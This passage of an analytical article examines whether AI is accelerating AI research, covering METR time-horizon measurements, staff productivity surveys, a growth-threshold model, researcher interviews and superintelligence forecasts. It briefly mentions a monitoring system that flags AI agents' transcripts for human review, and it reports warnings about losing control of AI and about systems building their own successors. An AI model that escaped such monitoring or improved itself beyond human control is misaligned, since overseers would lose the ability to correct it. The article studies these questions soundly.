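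Even so, about 30,000 agents were active at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform in August, according to Mint. A monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work each week for further automatic checks, and about 50 of these reach a person.

### Why time horizons have become hard to measure

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known outside measure. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI system. The system usually does worse on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results:

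chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs to do the task, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon.

Anthropic reports that this horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. It has been doubling about every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven.

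METR reported only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours, because few of METR's tasks are long enough to test such a system. With so few long tasks, one more success or failure can move the estimate by hours. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive, since a person has to work for two weeks to confirm the length of a two-week task.

A horizon of 16 hours also sounds more reliable than it is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the same model's 80 per cent horizon as 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the 50 per cent horizon were exactly 16 hours, b would be about 0.85, and the curve would give these chances:

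| Time a skilled person needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 32% |

A laboratory could make good use of a system that completes a third of its week-long tasks, provided that someone can tell which third.

Progress on this measure has been faster than forecasters expected. In a survey that began on 20 April 2026, the institute asked how long the longest 80 per cent horizon, then 1.5 hours, would be by the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Eighteen days later METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, and this one model accounted for most of the increase that both groups had expected for the year.

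### Is AI research as a whole going faster?

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when allowed to use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but programmers may be no better at estimating the effect. When METR surveyed technical workers in 2026, they reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

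METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines a risk report Anthropic published in February 2026, makes the same criticism of staff surveys. It also argues that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. So staff may be exaggerating how much AI helps them, but a laboratory can't assume it is safe just because people still do part of the work.

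Higher output per person doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, and progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading laboratories has been doubling or tripling every year, while the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. This growth could explain much of the recent acceleration in time horizons even if AI had contributed nothing.

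Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model in September 2026, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. AI could still have made progress 50 per cent faster without meeting that threshold. That month Ramez Naam, who had long expected more intelligent minds to be harder to design, examined the laboratories' own charts and found that results on OpenAI's real research tasks were flat.

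The management scholar Mohamed El Louadi went further in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), arguing that no AI system had ever shown sustained self-improvement and that people had devised every major advance of 2023 to 2025. He also pointed out that annual spending on research had risen from $52 billion to about $250 billion while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. MMLU is a poor choice for this argument because gains had to shrink as scores approached 100 per cent. His point about who devised the advances was stronger, though he made it before the agents of 2026 had run any research projects.

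### Does each gain lead to a larger one?

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most careful attempt to answer this. They ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if laboratories stopped adding staff and chips. In doing so, they apply the growth threshold from the earlier models to current data.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Their loop works like this:

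1. A model that scores one point higher makes research x per cent more productive.
2. The extra research makes algorithms about x per cent more efficient. (The paper assumes this because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year.)
3. Each 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises the next model's score by about 0.065 points.

One point therefore leads to 0.065 × x further points. If x is about 15 or more, each point leads to at least one more, and the acceleration sustains itself.

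Cunningham and colleagues estimate x by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. If AI has since made research four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff believe, productivity has risen by 9 per cent per point. The table also gives the gain per point for smaller speed-ups and for the speed-up that would reach the threshold.

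| Total speed-up of research over 16 points | Gain per point | Further points that each point leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.1% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 4.4% | 0.29 |
| 4 | 9.1% | 0.59 |
| 9.4 | 15% | about 1 |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also note that research effort rises by less than staff productivity, because much of that effort consists of experiments that need chips.

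The conclusion is less certain than the table makes it look. The paper assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but it also cites a 2026 estimate of ten times. With that figure and the same research effort, the threshold falls from 15 per cent to about 7 per cent, which the fourfold speed-up is enough to pass but a twofold one is not. But if OpenAI's hundredfold increase in coding means research effort has been growing faster than the paper assumes, the threshold is higher.

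An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those points brought a 19 per cent gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

A loop below the threshold still matters. Suppose each point leads to 0.29 of another, as in the table's second row. That 0.29 leads to a further 0.29 × 0.29, and so on:

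1 + 0.29 + 0.08 + 0.02 + … ≈ 1.4

In the long run, growth in staff and chips would then produce about 1.4 times as much progress as it would without the loop. If that growth stopped, progress would gradually slow.

The loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then fall back below it. Suppose training a model requires two processes, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process a hundred times as efficient, the total compute needed falls from 100 units to 50.5. No improvement to that process alone can make training more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", especially where results are easy to check. AI might also become very good at improving algorithms while improving more slowly at most other work, so progress could accelerate inside a laboratory with little effect on the rest of the economy.

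Laboratories could narrow these uncertainties by publishing the share of their research budgets that they spend on running AI models to do research. They must know this figure, but it isn't public. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers would barely help, adding many automated ones might not help much either.

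### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of these measurements existed. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from non-profits, start-ups and large technology firms.

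Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But sixteen gave technical reasons for doubting explosive growth, most commonly limited compute, which came up in 11 interviews. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought ideas were easy to generate and the hard part was telling good ones from bad. The 2026 results look much like what they expected.

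Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw large obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome. People in the companies said they had seen one objection after another proved false. Academics worked in a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion there risked being taken for "a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies have an incentive to impress investors. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join a company pursuing it, so the split may reflect where people choose to work as much as what they have seen there.

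The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited, 25 accepted, including ten found through recommendations and personal contacts. One participant suggested a useful milestone, a 40-hour time horizon, which he thought might take another five doublings to reach. By the following spring, Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least three doublings above the one or two hours that participants had mentioned.

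Half of the 20 participants with a clear opinion expected companies to keep their best research systems for internal use. If they are right, outside groups such as METR will increasingly be measuring systems that the laboratories have already surpassed.

A year after the interviews, company researchers and academics signed a joint paper. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Dawn Song of Meta. According to a Korean news report (정, 2026, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*), they wrote that within two years AI could automate most AI research projects that now take months. They define an intelligence explosion as years of progress in a few months, and warn that losing control of AI could in the most extreme case lead to human extinction. They want governments to require companies to report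 how much of their research they have automated, to place resident inspectors inside the companies, and to be able to reduce or pause development.

The list of authors is remarkable, but the two main pieces of evidence in the news report are Anthropic's own figures, the 80 per cent of code and the 26 per cent of research. Extrapolating the research figure is risky. A straight line from 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August reaches 51 per cent the following February, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches 92 per cent. Neither curve shows how much faster research would go, because Anthropic's figures measure how the work is divided between people and machines.

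Forecasts of when superintelligence would arrive moved both later and earlier during this period. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario in which AI automated coding and became superintelligent in 2027. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reports that the group moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034 in December 2025. By September 2026, the group expected superintelligence in one to ten years, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

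The mood was more urgent by November. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, according to *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams). More than half of the AI researchers in a survey covered by *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. This shows how worried they are, but people can want a slowdown without expecting an intelligence explosion.

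Cunningham and colleagues quote two more specific forecasts. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. In August 2025 METR had asked forecasters whether effective compute, which combines chips with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. The gap is partly because different people were asked at different times, but the questions also differ, since an AI system could design its own successor and still have to wait just as long for the chips to train it.
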